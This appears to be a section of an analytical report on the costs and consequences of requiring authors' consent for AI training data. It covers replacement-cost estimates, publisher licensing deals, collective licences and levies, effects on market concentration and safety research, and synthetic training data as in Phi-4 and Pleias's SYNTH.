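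National copyright law also has limited reach, because it generally governs only copying within the country's borders. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued the developer Stability AI in London but dropped its main claim about training after failing to show that the training had happened in the UK. In November 2025, the High Court rejected Getty's argument that the model itself was an infringing copy, because the model did not store the pictures. A developer can therefore train a model abroad and offer it to British users with much less legal risk than if it had trained the model in Britain. For a consent rule to change how developers train, a country would have to apply it to the models sold there, wherever they were trained.

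## The bill for paying every author, and who could pay it

If a country applied a consent rule to every model sold there, developers would have to buy much of the text they now take for free. Nobody has tried to buy text on that scale, so its price is unknown. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) instead estimates what it would cost to hire people to write the training data from scratch.

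### Six billion hours of typing

Kandpal and Raffel estimated the cost of writing a text from its word count, regardless of quality. They assumed that a writer produces 30 words a minute, an ordinary typing speed that leaves almost no time for thought. They set pay at $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At these rates, a 2,000-word blog post costs about $4 and a 70,000-word novel about $150.

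The figures are deliberately low, so that the conclusion would hold despite almost any objection to the details. This method puts the cost of writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, whereas its 15th edition cost $32 million before printing.

They applied the method to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, and compared the result with each model's training cost, which included chips, energy and, for some models, research staff salaries. Paying for the text would generally have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training. The ratio was 300 for GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was unusually cheap to train.

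The same arithmetic works for the 15 trillion tokens on which the Swiss team trained Apertus:

- 15 trillion tokens, at three quarters of a word each, make about 11 trillion words.
- At 30 words a minute, those words take 6.25 billion hours to write.
- At $3.85 an hour, the wages come to about $24 billion.

For the 36 trillion tokens behind Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, the bill would be about $58 billion.

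Kandpal and Raffel then compared the cost of the data with the annual revenues of ten organisations that had recently trained large models. The cost exceeded 10% of revenue for eight of them and total revenue for three. They concluded that only the wealthiest companies could pay even these wages.

Revenues have grown a great deal since. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026, put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. A $24 billion bill is about a quarter of that, but each company would have to pay for its own permission, so together they would owe $48 billion, and revenue is not spare cash. However, a licence that lasted several years could cover several generations of models. The leading developers could probably now pay the bill, though with difficulty. For a project like GPT-NL, it would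 be more than a thousand times the starting budget.

### Why replacement cost is not a price

A buyer pays the cost of remaking something only if nobody will sell the existing one for less. All this text already exists, and an owner who licenses an article to one developer can still license it to another, so no single buyer needs to cover the whole cost of writing it.

Any single work is also worth little to the buyer. In an essay for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, the law professor Matthew Sag puts the marginal contribution of any single book or social media post at "approximately zero". A developer would do without a blogger who asked for too much, which pushes the price of ordinary writing far below the cost of paying someone to type it.

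Large owners are in a better position to bargain. A scientific publisher may control most of the good text on a subject, and a newspaper may reasonably fear that a model trained on its archive will take its readers. Either can hold out for more than the text cost to write. If that cost were the same as the *Britannica*'s, about 80 cents a word, 11 trillion words would come to $9 trillion.

The $24 billion is therefore best read as a low estimate of how much work developers have received without paying for it. Whether they owe anyone for that work is a separate dispute. Kandpal and Raffel think they do, but also illustrate the opposing view with the example of a software engineer who reads a blog post about a programming language, makes her company's product faster and gets a raise, though nobody thinks she owes the blogger a share. A consent rule would let the blogger refuse and leave the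 price to bargaining, but it would not settle which view is fair.

The Anthropic settlement's $3,000 a book is an appealing alternative yardstick because it was actually paid. It is 20 times what the replacement method gives for a 70,000-word novel. At that rate, the whole 15 trillion tokens would cost roughly $480 billion.

But damages for piracy apply to each work, whatever its length. If the same corpus consisted of 500-word web pages, it would cost over $67 trillion at $3,000 a page, around two thirds of the world's annual economic output. A method that gives either $480 billion or $67 trillion for the same number of words, depending on how they are divided into works, can't be measuring the value of text. Damages are also meant partly to deter, whereas a licence fee has to be low enough for somebody to pay it voluntarily.

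### What developers pay now

Actual licences are a better guide, although most contracts are confidential and the best-known prices come from press reports. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report on News Corp's deal with Meta. Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026) gives the prices of OpenAI's deals, and the *Columbia Journalism Review* gives the price that Amazon pays *The New York Times*. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) gives the terms of Anthropic's first paid deal with a news publisher.

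| Owner | Developer | Reported price | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | Over $250 million | Five years |
| News Corp | Meta | Up to $50 million a year | Three years |
| *The New York Times* | Amazon | $20–25 million a year | Several years |
| Other news publishers | OpenAI | Offers of $1–5 million a year in 2024 | Permission to train |
| People Inc. | Meta | Undisclosed | Flat fee for unlimited access, several years |
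| Reach | Amazon | Undisclosed | Payment according to use |
| Condé Nast | Meta | Undisclosed | Several years |
| Associated Press | Anthropic | Undisclosed | Polling data for Election Night 2026 |

These sums are small for a frontier developer, though large for a newspaper. If a developer paid 1,000 publishers $5 million a year each, the top of OpenAI's usual range, it would spend $5 billion a year. Stratton's *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees* argues in general terms that developers could afford professionally created works and manage the number of licences involved. The market is still much smaller than that. A brief by American publishers, cited on the Copyright Alliance's *AI Copyright Licensing* page, lists over 30 direct deals for text. The Alliance values the market at $2.5 billion and says it will reach $30 billion within the decade, but the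 Alliance lobbies for rightholders and has an interest in a large number.

One of these deals can be used to estimate a very rough price per word. Sag calculates that *The New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to produce 15 trillion tokens, which implies that it publishes around 36 million words a year. If it had published at that rate since 1851, and Amazon's payment covered the whole archive, Amazon would be paying a little over a third of a cent per word each year. Eleven trillion words at that price would cost about $40 billion a year. The average web page would surely sell for much less than the *Times*, so this is more of a ceiling on today's prices than a forecast.

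Many of these payments also buy something other than training. Chatbots increasingly look up current articles before they answer, so developers need daily access to them. Sag describes OpenAI's deals with News Corp and Axel Springer as a fee for getting past the paywall plus a licence to show users summaries, and doubts that any deal is purely about permission to train. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), a legal guide, states by contrast that many agreements do cover training, and that they routinely include rights to display summaries, rules on deleting the data, usage reports and protection against lawsuits.

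The trend supports Sag. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 AI licensing deals, finds that training is becoming less common in them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Anthropic's purchase of polling data from the Associated Press fits that pattern. In August 2026, media executives said Anthropic believed fair use covered its use of publishers' articles and had no plans to license any. Three months later, it bought the polling data to answer questions on the night of the midterm elections, and Ehsan notes that the report of the deal does not mention the agency's archive.

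Current prices could therefore overstate or understate the cost of a consent rule. They include things the rule would not require, which makes them too high. But owners negotiated them while developers could still hope to train for free and win in court. The rule would remove that option, and owners of important archives would ask for more.

Reddit shows how much that alternative matters. OpenAI and Google both pay for its data. *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Reddit's shares fell 21% in August 2026, the worst drop in its history, when it failed to announce any new data deals. *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026) reports that by October the company was planning to test a version of the site that only logged-in users can read, partly to keep AI companies from scraping it. A consent rule would give Reddit similar leverage over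 developers without requiring readers to log in.

### Finding the authors

Each deal above covers thousands of works and involves one seller, but most web text has no such seller. Sag argues that licensing "does not scale" because there are too few large owners with clear rights, and those few do not have enough text. He illustrates this with the 316,000-year figure. He adds that even a developer who could wait that long would end up with the wrong text, because a general-purpose model needs far more variety than a newspaper contains.

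Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub had made a similar argument to the US Copyright Office. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Copyright Licensing and Human Advancement* (2024) quotes them as saying that getting consent at the necessary scale is not feasible "even when the identity of a work and its owner is known". Microsoft would have to pay for the licences, so it has a financial interest in this argument.

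The owner of a text is usually unknown. Kandpal and Raffel note that developers who copy a web page record its address and the date, but seldom its author. Web pages can carry an author's name in a hidden tag, but few do, because the tag makes little practical difference to search engines. Even with a name, a developer would need more information to pay the author.

Finding authors could easily cost more than paying them. Administering the Anthropic settlement cost about $31 a work, even though those books were unusually easy to trace. Under the replacement estimate, a 2,000-word blog post would earn its author $4. If all 15 trillion tokens came from such posts, there would be more than 5 billion of them, and handling them at $31 each would cost about $174 billion, seven times what the authors would receive. Handling each writer once, instead of each work separately, would cut this cost sharply,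 since many bloggers have written hundreds of posts.

Sag and Stratton disagree less than their titles and slogans suggest. Stratton's article covers only professional work, mainly from publishers, and the numbers support his case there. Sag writes about the rest of the web, and nobody has shown how a developer could license that piece by piece. Under a consent rule, developers would probably pay for most professional writing and get rather little of the everyday writing that Comma also lacked.

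### Who gains when text is expensive

High licensing costs hurt small developers more than large ones. The economist Christian Peukert, writing in the same ProMarket series, argues that licensing adds fixed costs because a developer needs specialists to negotiate each agreement, audit it and fit the data into its systems. Google could easily afford a fixed cost of $50 million, but it would put most start-ups out of business. Only the largest publishers and platforms can negotiate directly, so Peukert expects consolidation among both data sellers and AI developers.

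Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google executive, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. Google signs a few more. A small regional paper in the same country gets nothing, though its articles may be just as useful for training.

Peukert also warns about exclusive deals that give one developer decades of news or scientific papers and shut out its rivals. This worry has less support, at least in news, where publishers can make more money by selling the same archive to several developers. According to Press Gazette's list and the recent reports, News Corp has sold to both OpenAI and Meta, Condé Nast to OpenAI, Amazon and Meta, and the Associated Press to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Peukert adds that volume discounts or early access can have the same effect as exclusivity, and outsiders can't rule that out because the contracts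 are confidential.

Licences may also need renewing, because old text loses value. Peukert cites his own field experiment, in which personalised news recommendations stopped improving click rates after a day and a half without fresh data on each reader. Most text keeps its value far longer than a reader's click history, but a model still needs to learn about new events and new software. Developers would therefore have to pay part of the bill every year, and a start-up would have to do so before it had many customers.

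Companies that already hold first-party data would gain the largest advantage. Korinek and Vipra (2024) report in *Concentrating Intelligence* that Google pretrains its models on material from YouTube, Meta on material from Facebook and Instagram, and xAI on posts from X. If a consent rule accepted terms of service as consent, these companies would pay nothing more for this material. A rival without a large platform, such as Anthropic, would have to buy similar data, possibly from its competitors. Korinek and Vipra add that data-rich companies are already blocking other developers' crawlers. Sag notes that the largest technology companies now own all but a few of the big platforms.

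Korinek and Vipra observe that privacy rules against passing personal data between firms, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, may strengthen the firms that hold the most data. One remedy they suggest is to make companies keep certain data separate, so that the owner of a social network could not train its language model on users' posts. A consent rule could have much the same effect if it required users to agree to AI training separately and explicitly, instead of through the terms of service. Few people change a default, so many users would probably not opt in, and the platforms would lose most of their head start, but all AI developers would then have less text to train on.

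First-party data doesn't guarantee dominance, either. Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a lagging firm can catch up if each extra batch of data helps less than the last. Billions of short posts may also be a poor substitute for books and papers.

### Standard terms, collective licences and a levy

If individual contracts favour the largest firms, one answer is collective licensing, which gives every buyer the same contract. Authors and publishers join these schemes voluntarily, so they keep the right to refuse.

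Several blanket licences now exist or are in preparation. The Copyright Clearance Center, an American licensing body, has described to the World Intellectual Property Organization a licence for training AI systems that a company's outside customers will use. Chambers calls it voluntary and non-exclusive. Sag questions whether the center has the rights holders' permission to sell it. Start-ups also offer blanket licences, including Created by Humans for books, though CEPA, an American think tank, reports concern that the market is fragmenting. Smith (2025), in *Licensing of Text for Generative AI*, expects voluntary collective licences to be valuable but thinks it is too early for a single standard.

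The most ambitious scheme is the RSL Collective. A website adds a file listing its terms for crawlers, and its owner can also join a blanket licence that covers all members at one price. According to the Reuters Institute, the collective had about 1,500 members by May 2026, including the Associated Press, *The Guardian*, Reddit and Wikipedia. The blanket licence was not yet active.

Getting publishers to negotiate together is difficult, and getting developers to pay is harder. In the United States, IAC, the parent of the magazine company Dotdash Meredith, tried to build a coalition for AI deals, but it collapsed because its members had conflicting interests, CJR reports. Almost every Danish news organisation negotiates through one body, DPCMO, but DPCMO has failed to reach a deal with OpenAI and sued the company in February 2026. Its chief executive, Karen Rønde, told the Reuters Institute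 that OpenAI and Google do not deny having trained on Danish articles, "but they will not pay for it".

A consent rule would change that negotiation, since a developer that wanted Danish news would have to buy it from DPCMO. But the rule might also let a body that controls nearly all of a country's journalism charge whatever it liked, and someone would then have to regulate the price.

Dividing the money is the other difficulty. Most of these schemes are modelled on music, where ASCAP, an American society of composers and publishers, sells blanket licences and divides the proceeds according to what people play. Sag thinks this would fail for language models because no reliable method can trace which books or posts shaped an answer. Kandpal and Raffel partly agree. They say that measuring a text's value exactly would mean training the model again without it, and that approximations that take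 less computation are still impractical or unreliable at this scale. Without a way to trace influence, the society Sag imagines for language models would have to divide its money equally among everyone who ever posted anything, and most shares would be too small to send.

He may be too pessimistic about the last step. ASCAP pays by direct deposit once a member has earned $1. If a society had $24 billion to divide among authors by word count, anyone with about 470 words in the training data would reach that threshold. Identifying those people would be a much bigger obstacle than the small size of their shares.

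Schemes that pay for work used in answers, rather than in training, avoid the tracing problem because the developer knows which articles its system looked up. In November 2026, Yahoo became the first customer of one such scheme, the Internet Licensing Collective (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). A publisher may earn less when the system only uses its article to check a fact, according to the extract in Deck (2026), *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*. ProRata, which builds search boxes for publishers' websites, gives half its advertising revenue to the publishers whose articles supplied the answer. Neither arrangement pays writers for work used in pretraining.

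Peukert would go further and have the law impose the terms. Under the statutory licence he proposes, any qualified developer could train on copyrighted web material for a fee that a public body would set and review. Larger companies would pay more of the total, and existing collecting societies would distribute the money. This would deal with both exclusive contracts and monopoly overpricing.

Paul Keller of Open Future prefers a levy on the revenue of every commercial model trained on publicly available material. Developers would owe nothing at the training stage. The proceeds could go to libraries, public-interest media and projects such as open encyclopaedias, as well as to rightholders. He compares this with GPT-NL, whose publishers share the revenue of a single model and get none of the money that larger companies make. A levy of 5%, a rate chosen here only as an illustration, would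 raise $5 billion a year from the $100 billion that Todd counted.

Of these schemes, a levy is the easiest for small developers to afford. The charge rises with revenue, so a university that gives its model away would pay nothing and a start-up would pay only once it had sales. A levy would also mean that no one had to find authors before training, although someone would still have to decide who gets the money.

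Neither a levy nor a statutory licence would satisfy a rule that requires consent. Keller acknowledges that owners would exchange the right to refuse for a right to be paid, and that rightholders have so far opposed the idea. Revenue sharing by contract, which Kandpal and Raffel also suggest, would preserve the right to refuse and spare developers from paying a lump sum, but someone would still have to find each author and get a signature.

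Governments could lower the barrier while respecting consent. Korinek and Vipra suggest public datasets for AI training. A state could buy licences once, on terms that let any developer use the text, and small firms would share a fixed cost that none could afford alone. Developers could also reduce their licensing costs by having models write much of the training data, but this raises other problems.

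### Fewer developers, and what that does to safety

If none of these remedies is in place and a consent rule reduces the number of developers, some people concerned about safety might welcome that. Korinek and Vipra warn that competition may tempt developers to cut corners on safety research to get ahead, and that efforts to make the market more competitive may conflict with efforts to regulate it for safety. They write that governments might have to give up some of the benefits of competition if AI became dangerous enough. Fewer developers would also be easier to supervise, since inspectors can watch three laboratories more closely than thirty.

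The same economists, Korinek and Vipra, also worry that if AI systems come to do most intellectual work, a concentrated market could give the systems' owners unprecedented power in business and politics. A laboratory with better models than its rivals can use them to build the next generation faster, and they think this might eventually leave one company so far ahead that it dominates the market. Expensive text would make it harder for anyone to catch up. In November 2024, about 20 months after the original GPT-4's release, they counted 16 laboratories whose models surpassed it, at a time when text cost newcomers little or nothing.

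Open models, which anyone can download and modify, let researchers outside the large companies study a model's inner workings and test safety methods on it. The companies seldom allow this with their own best systems. Kandpal and Raffel report a concern that compulsory payment would shut out smaller research groups. Korinek and Vipra value open release for the competition and innovation it brings, but they also point out that it would no longer be feasible if such models posed severe risks, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. Losing open models would hinder safety research somewhat, but it might also prevent some misuse. Models already in circulation would remain available, so the loss to research would grow gradually as those models aged.

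Whether these effects help or harm safety overall depends on which developers drop out. The leading companies, which are the ones racing, could probably pay $24 billion, or even $58 billion. Universities, public institutes and start-ups could not, and they add little to the race while supplying much of the independent scrutiny. A consent rule that worked through private contracts would therefore probably do safety more harm than good, considering only its effect on market concentration.

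This could be wrong in two ways. If owners demanded far more than the replacement cost, even the leading developers would have to train on less text, and the race might slow for everyone. If only some countries adopted the rule, developers elsewhere could keep training on free text and selling to everyone else. The companies bound by the rule would then face more pressure to cut corners, even though there were fewer of them.

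## Phi-4 and SYNTH: replacing collected text with synthetic text

Having a model write training text costs far less than paying people to write it. Pleias, the French company behind Common Corpus, used about 6,100 hours of Nvidia H100 chip time to produce SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion synthetic tokens, according to *It's All Training* (2026). At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that comes to about $18,000. Paying typists to write the same number of words at $3.85 an hour, the wage used in Kandpal and Raffel's estimate, would cost about $128 million.

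A developer short of permitted text would therefore be strongly tempted to generate more. Doing so is worthwhile only if a model learns as much from synthetic text as it would from collected text.

### Rewording and generating

Rewording starts with a document that someone has already written. The developer splits it into passages and asks a teacher model to rewrite each one, for example as an encyclopaedia entry or a list of questions and answers. A filter discards poor results, and the rest goes into the training data, often alongside the original. In a talk to engineers, Singh (2026) gave the example of rewording "Python dictionary keys must be hashable" as "A Python dictionary requires hashable keys". The student model is trained on the same fact in several different wordings. The procedure does not guarantee that a new version keeps the original meaning, so developers have to check that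 separately.

In the other method, the teacher writes something new. The developer picks a seed, such as a fact, a topic or a maths question, and adds instructions about form, difficulty and intended reader. The teacher might then write an exercise with a worked solution, criticise its own draft and revise it. Where possible, a program checks the result, for instance by running any code it contains. The developer has to vary the instructions because a model given similar prompts tends to write similar text.

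The two methods correspond roughly to the Type 1 text that GPT-NL's developers accepted and the Type 2 text that they refused.

### Phi-4

Microsoft used both methods for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model released in December 2024. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes pretraining on about 10 trillion tokens in the following mix.

| Source | Share of training tokens | Distinct tokens (billions) | Average passes |
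|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | 40% | 290 | 13.8 |
| Reworded web pages | 15% | 290 | 5.2 |
| Web pages | 15% | 1,300 | 1.2 |
| Program code, some of it synthetic | 20% | 820 | 2.4 |
| Academic papers, books and similar text | 10% | 580 | 1.7 |

Models generated at least 55% of Phi-4's training data. Phi-4 outscored its teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on two hard tests. It scored 56.1 against 50.6 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 80.4 against 74.6 on MATH. But on SimpleQA, which asks for short, obscure facts, it scored 3.0 against GPT-4o's 39.4. Phi-4's small size accounts for much of that gap, since Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters scored only 5.4.

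A side experiment gives cleaner evidence. The Phi team trained two 13-billion-parameter models without any original web pages and compared them with the previous Phi model, which was trained on both web and synthetic text. The model trained on purely synthetic text gained 12.1 points on the HumanEval programming test and 4.9 on MATH, but lost 14.8 on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz. The other model, whose training data was half reworded web pages, lost 7.7 points on TriviaQA. Models trained only on synthetic text also produced more made-up facts. The team therefore kept ordinary web pages in the final mix, although some mixes with more synthetic text scored slightly better on average.

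The seeds for Phi-4's synthetic text came from web pages, books, forums and code repositories, so the model doesn't show that developers can do without collected text, although it is sometimes taken as proof of that. Abdin and colleagues found that questions written by people worked much better than synthetic ones, and that small errors in a seed could badly damage the text made from it. They had licences for some of the books, but a consent rule would require permission for the other seeds unless its drafters exempted them.

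### SYNTH

Pleias went further and trained models on nothing but synthetic text. It started with 58,698 Wikipedia articles, mostly from a list of articles that Wikipedia's editors consider vital, plus some recipes and a few other documents. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about 81,000 requests for examples of questions, answers and reasoning. Pleias then trained smaller models on these examples to generate the synthetic text. One, built on Google's Gemma 3 12B, wrote questions about a passage. Another received the question, the passage and a related passage, and wrote the reasoning and an answer.

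The team ran each passage through this process 100 times, varying the type of question, its difficulty, the language and the imagined reader. A fifth of the questions had a false premise, no clear answer or a similar problem, so that the student model would learn to refuse, correct or hedge. For arithmetic, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B worked from about 3,000 problem templates, with a program changing the numbers and recalculating the solutions. The seed articles held about 80 million tokens, so each seed token yielded roughly a thousand synthetic ones.

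To see how much the data contributed, Pleias trained the same 600-million-parameter model on three datasets.

| Training data | 22 multiple-choice tests | 8 open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | 42.2 | 24.3 |
| English Wikipedia, about 17 passes | 26.1 | 10.2 |
| Educational PDFs, about 1.2 passes | 25.1 | 13.5 |

This large gap is partly an effect of format. SYNTH consists largely of questions and answers, while the other two models were trained on ordinary prose and only briefly fine-tuned to answer questions. They scored about as well as guessing on the multiple-choice tests. Pleias's models trailed Qwen3-0.6B, a conventional model of similar size, by 4.7 points on the multiple-choice tests and 0.7 on the open-ended ones. But Pleias's 600-million-parameter model was trained on only 158 billion tokens, less than a two-hundredth of Qwen's 36 trillion.

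This is the most encouraging result so far for a developer under a consent rule, because the rule would allow Wikipedia as a seed. A student model apparently learns much more from a small stock of open text when a capable model rewrites it than when the student trains on the original 17 times.

The student's factual accuracy and coverage still depend heavily on the seeds. Pleias tested its largest model on about 600 subjects whose Wikipedia articles had been left out of SYNTH. The model declined to answer on 67% of them, and 62% of the checkable claims in its remaining answers were right, compared with 82% for subjects among the seeds. OLMoE, which was trained on web text and uses about as many parameters at a time, declined on 7% and was right 81% of the time. SYNTH also contains no programming tasks. Pleias concedes in its release post, *SYNTH* (2025), that fully synthetic training can't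 yet realistically produce anything like GPT-5.

### What developers already do

Even without a consent rule, a shortage of good text has already pushed at least one developer towards synthetic data. Poolside, an American company that builds coding models, had a pool of about 27 trillion distinct tokens, according to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). It filtered this pool so strictly for its first model, Laguna M.1, that training repeated the best text too often. For its next model, Laguna XS.2, it loosened the filter and reworded documents in large numbers.

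In their talk *The Messy Reality of Scale*, Abdin and McHardy (2026) said that synthetic text made up 13% of XS.2's pretraining mix and that Poolside's synthetic collection had by then reached six trillion tokens. Abdin, who was also first author of the Phi-4 report, does not regard such text as a replacement for human writing, at least for now.

Other disclosures also show large amounts of synthetic text, though they measure different things. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model trained on 17 trillion tokens. Its developers generated over eight trillion synthetic tokens for it. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset includes about two trillion reworded tokens. The paper's own best results came from mixes that were 60–80% synthetic. The frontier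 laboratories have built synthetic datasets too, but *It's All Training* notes that none of them is public, so outsiders don't know what share of a frontier model's training text other models wrote.

The best-known evidence that data rights influence the use of synthetic data comes from *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (Kapania, Ballard and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 19 AI practitioners and 10 specialists in responsible AI between May and August 2024. One practitioner said that generating data avoided the "lengthier processes" of securing data rights. Another said that the company had to delete real customers' feedback after 30 days and answer requests under European privacy law, but had no such duties for a synthetic version. Practitioners also acknowledged that the law on this was unclear.

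Only one person mentioned rights, which is weak evidence that permission is a main reason for using synthetic data. Practitioners also cited cost, speed, better performance and an advantage over competitors. One said that companies all start with the same web data and can set themselves apart by what they generate from it.

Abdin and colleagues reject the description of synthetic data as a "cheap substitute". They explain that a person's written solution to a maths problem may open with the final answer, which a model predicting one token at a time cannot yet work out. A synthetic solution can put the steps in an order the model can follow. Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025) report in *BeyondWeb* that training on their reworded text was up to 7.7 times faster than training on open web data. They work at DatologyAI, which sells data curation, so that figure is probably close to the best case.

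Developers would evidently use synthetic data with or without a consent rule, but the rule would probably lead them to use more of it by making the alternatives worse. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), a 400-million-parameter model trained repeatedly on only 0.4 billion tokens of human text, until it stopped improving, averaged 43.6 on nine tests. The same model averaged 48.4 when it had all the fresh text it could use.

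A frontier developer restricted to Common Corpus would have 2 trillion tokens and might want 36 trillion. At Pleias's rate, generating the missing 34 trillion would take about 2.6 million chip-hours and cost roughly $8 million, compared with about $54 billion for the typists. But rewording can't add facts that were in neither the source nor the teacher model, and the Phi-4 and SYNTH results suggest that breadth of knowledge would suffer first.

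### Does the teacher need permission too?

GPT-NL's developers asked for permission more carefully than almost anyone, but Phi-4 generated some of the Dutch sentences in their training data. Phi-4 was itself trained on output from GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained partly on unlicensed web text. Anyone writing a consent rule has to decide whether such sentences count as consented data.

Suppose the rule requires permission only for the text a model is trained on. A developer that already owns a strong model, trained on everything it could find, could have that model write textbooks on chemistry, contract law and every other subject, then train a new model on them. The developer would comply with the rule because it owns the textbooks, but the writers whose books were used to train the first model would be neither asked nor paid. A developer might also feed unlicensed articles to the first model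 and train the new one only on the reworded versions. Drafters could stop this second method by requiring permission for source documents as well as training text, but that requirement would not cover the textbooks, which have no source document.

Under this answer, the rule would slow capabilities very little. It would also help the companies that already have the best teachers. The terms of service of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have for some years barred customers from using a model's output to build competing models, and van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook, list copyright and terms of use among the risks of synthetic data. A newcomer could not lawfully buy its textbooks from the leading laboratories. (Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, was unusually well placed to use GPT-4o for Phi-4.)

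These bans give AI companies more control over the text their models write than most authors have had over the text those models learned from. But according to Pleias's release post, the developers of the main open models, including Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, no longer restrict what people do with the output. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supplied the examples for SYNTH's generators, is not an open model.

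Pleias argues in the same post that open seeds and unrestricted output are together enough to make a dataset releasable in most jurisdictions. That may be right, but the argument covers only publishing the data and leaves out the people who wrote the teacher's training text. Some doubt remains even about the seeds, because Pleias chose a licence for SYNTH that requires only attribution, although Wikipedia's is share-alike. This works if the generators used Wikipedia's facts, which copyright doesn't protect, but not its wording.

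If a model's output counts as consented only when the model itself was trained only on licensed and consented data, few models can serve as teachers. The Comma models come close, though there is some doubt about transcripts and stray chatbot text, and GPT-NL doesn't qualify because of Phi-4. The Comma models and GPT-NL are all far weaker than GPT-4o.

That may matter less than expected for rewording. *It's All Training* cites a finding by Maini and colleagues that, for a fixed amount of computation, a rewording model gains little from having more than about 3 billion parameters. The source document supplies the facts, so the teacher mostly has to write clearly. Comma has 7 billion parameters and might be good enough, although a well-trained 3-billion-parameter model could easily write better.

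Writing hard problems with correct solutions takes a more capable teacher. When Microsoft built a reasoning version of Phi-4, it switched to o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, as the teacher, according to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025). A developer under a strict rule would have no equivalent, so it would have to start with a weak teacher, train a somewhat better student, and use that student as the next teacher. Phi-4's lead over GPT-4o on two tests suggests this is possible where a program can check the answers or the teacher can vote among several attempts. Abdin and McHardy add that breaking a task into easier steps helps a teacher that would otherwise rely on its biases.

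Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, avoid an outside teacher in another way. Their generator learns how documents in a pretraining dataset relate to one another, then writes a vast new collection, and the model trains on this collection together with the original dataset. If a developer trained such a generator from scratch on licensed text, its output would derive only from licensed text. It is unknown how close any of these methods could bring a developer to the frontier.

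A strict rule would also need to either cover or exempt models that only select text. Microsoft selected web pages for Phi-4 using small classifiers trained on about a million labels from a language model. The classifiers added no text to the training data, but the language model's judgements of quality influenced which pages were included. A rule that covered this kind of selection would disqualify much of today's carefully filtered text.

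Legal scholars have begun to sort synthetic data into kinds. Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2026), in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*, propose three:

- **Transformed data** alters a collected dataset while keeping chosen statistical properties, usually to hide details such as patients' exact ages.
- **Augmented data** extends a collected dataset, using assumptions about the world to fill its gaps.
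- **Simulated data** comes almost entirely from background knowledge, such as the rules of a game or the laws of gravity.

Cofone and colleagues are concerned with privacy, data quality and competition, not copyright, and their scheme would need an addition to work for a consent rule. A reworded article resembles transformed data, and Phi-4's exercises resemble augmented data. A textbook that a teacher model generates from a bare prompt would look like simulated data, since no document goes in, but it depends on the millions of documents the model was trained on. Chess games generated from the rules of chess have no such dependence. Cofone and colleagues argue that the law should consider the risks of a particular use, not whether data is "real" or synthetic. The equivalent for a consent rule would be to consider what the generator was trained on.

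The second answer fits the purpose of a consent rule much better, but it is harder to enforce. An inspector who has only the finished text can't reliably tell which model generated it, let alone what that model was trained on, so the rule would depend on developers' records. The first answer is easy to administer but would give authors very little protection. Specialists interviewed by Kapania and colleagues worried about this, because synthetic data takes away people's ways of controlling data about them.

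### Experts, users and automatic checks

Developers can also pay specialists to write new text. This raises no problem of consent, since the contract can cover training, but it is slow and expensive. At $100 an hour and 30 words a minute, which is faster than a chemist could write hard problems, a billion tokens would cost about $42 million. The first fine-tuning stage of Phi-4's post-training used around 8 billion tokens, which would cost over $300 million at that rate. Expert writing is therefore practical for small, valuable sets of examples but far too expensive for pretraining. Even for small sets, a model can be an alternative. One of Kapania's interviewees used one to produce expert-level maths and science data without recruiting any experts.

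Companies with popular chatbots have plenty of conversations with users, which show what people want help with and where the model fails. However, a user can agree only to the use of her own words, not to the use of a newspaper article or a colleague's email that she pastes into the chat. The chatbot wrote the other half of the conversation, so the question of lineage applies there too. Privacy law also limits what companies may keep, as the practitioner with the 30-day deadline found.

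Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers needs the least human prose, because a developer must supply problems and a way to check the answers, but no written solutions. Microsoft gathered tens of millions of problems for Phi-4, partly from public websites. Generating problems from templates, as Pleias did for arithmetic, avoids the need to collect them, at least for simple subjects.

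The model must also succeed sometimes at the start, or there is nothing to reward. For a related training method, Abdin and colleagues kept only the problems that the model solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A base model weakened by a consent rule would start with fewer problems in that range.

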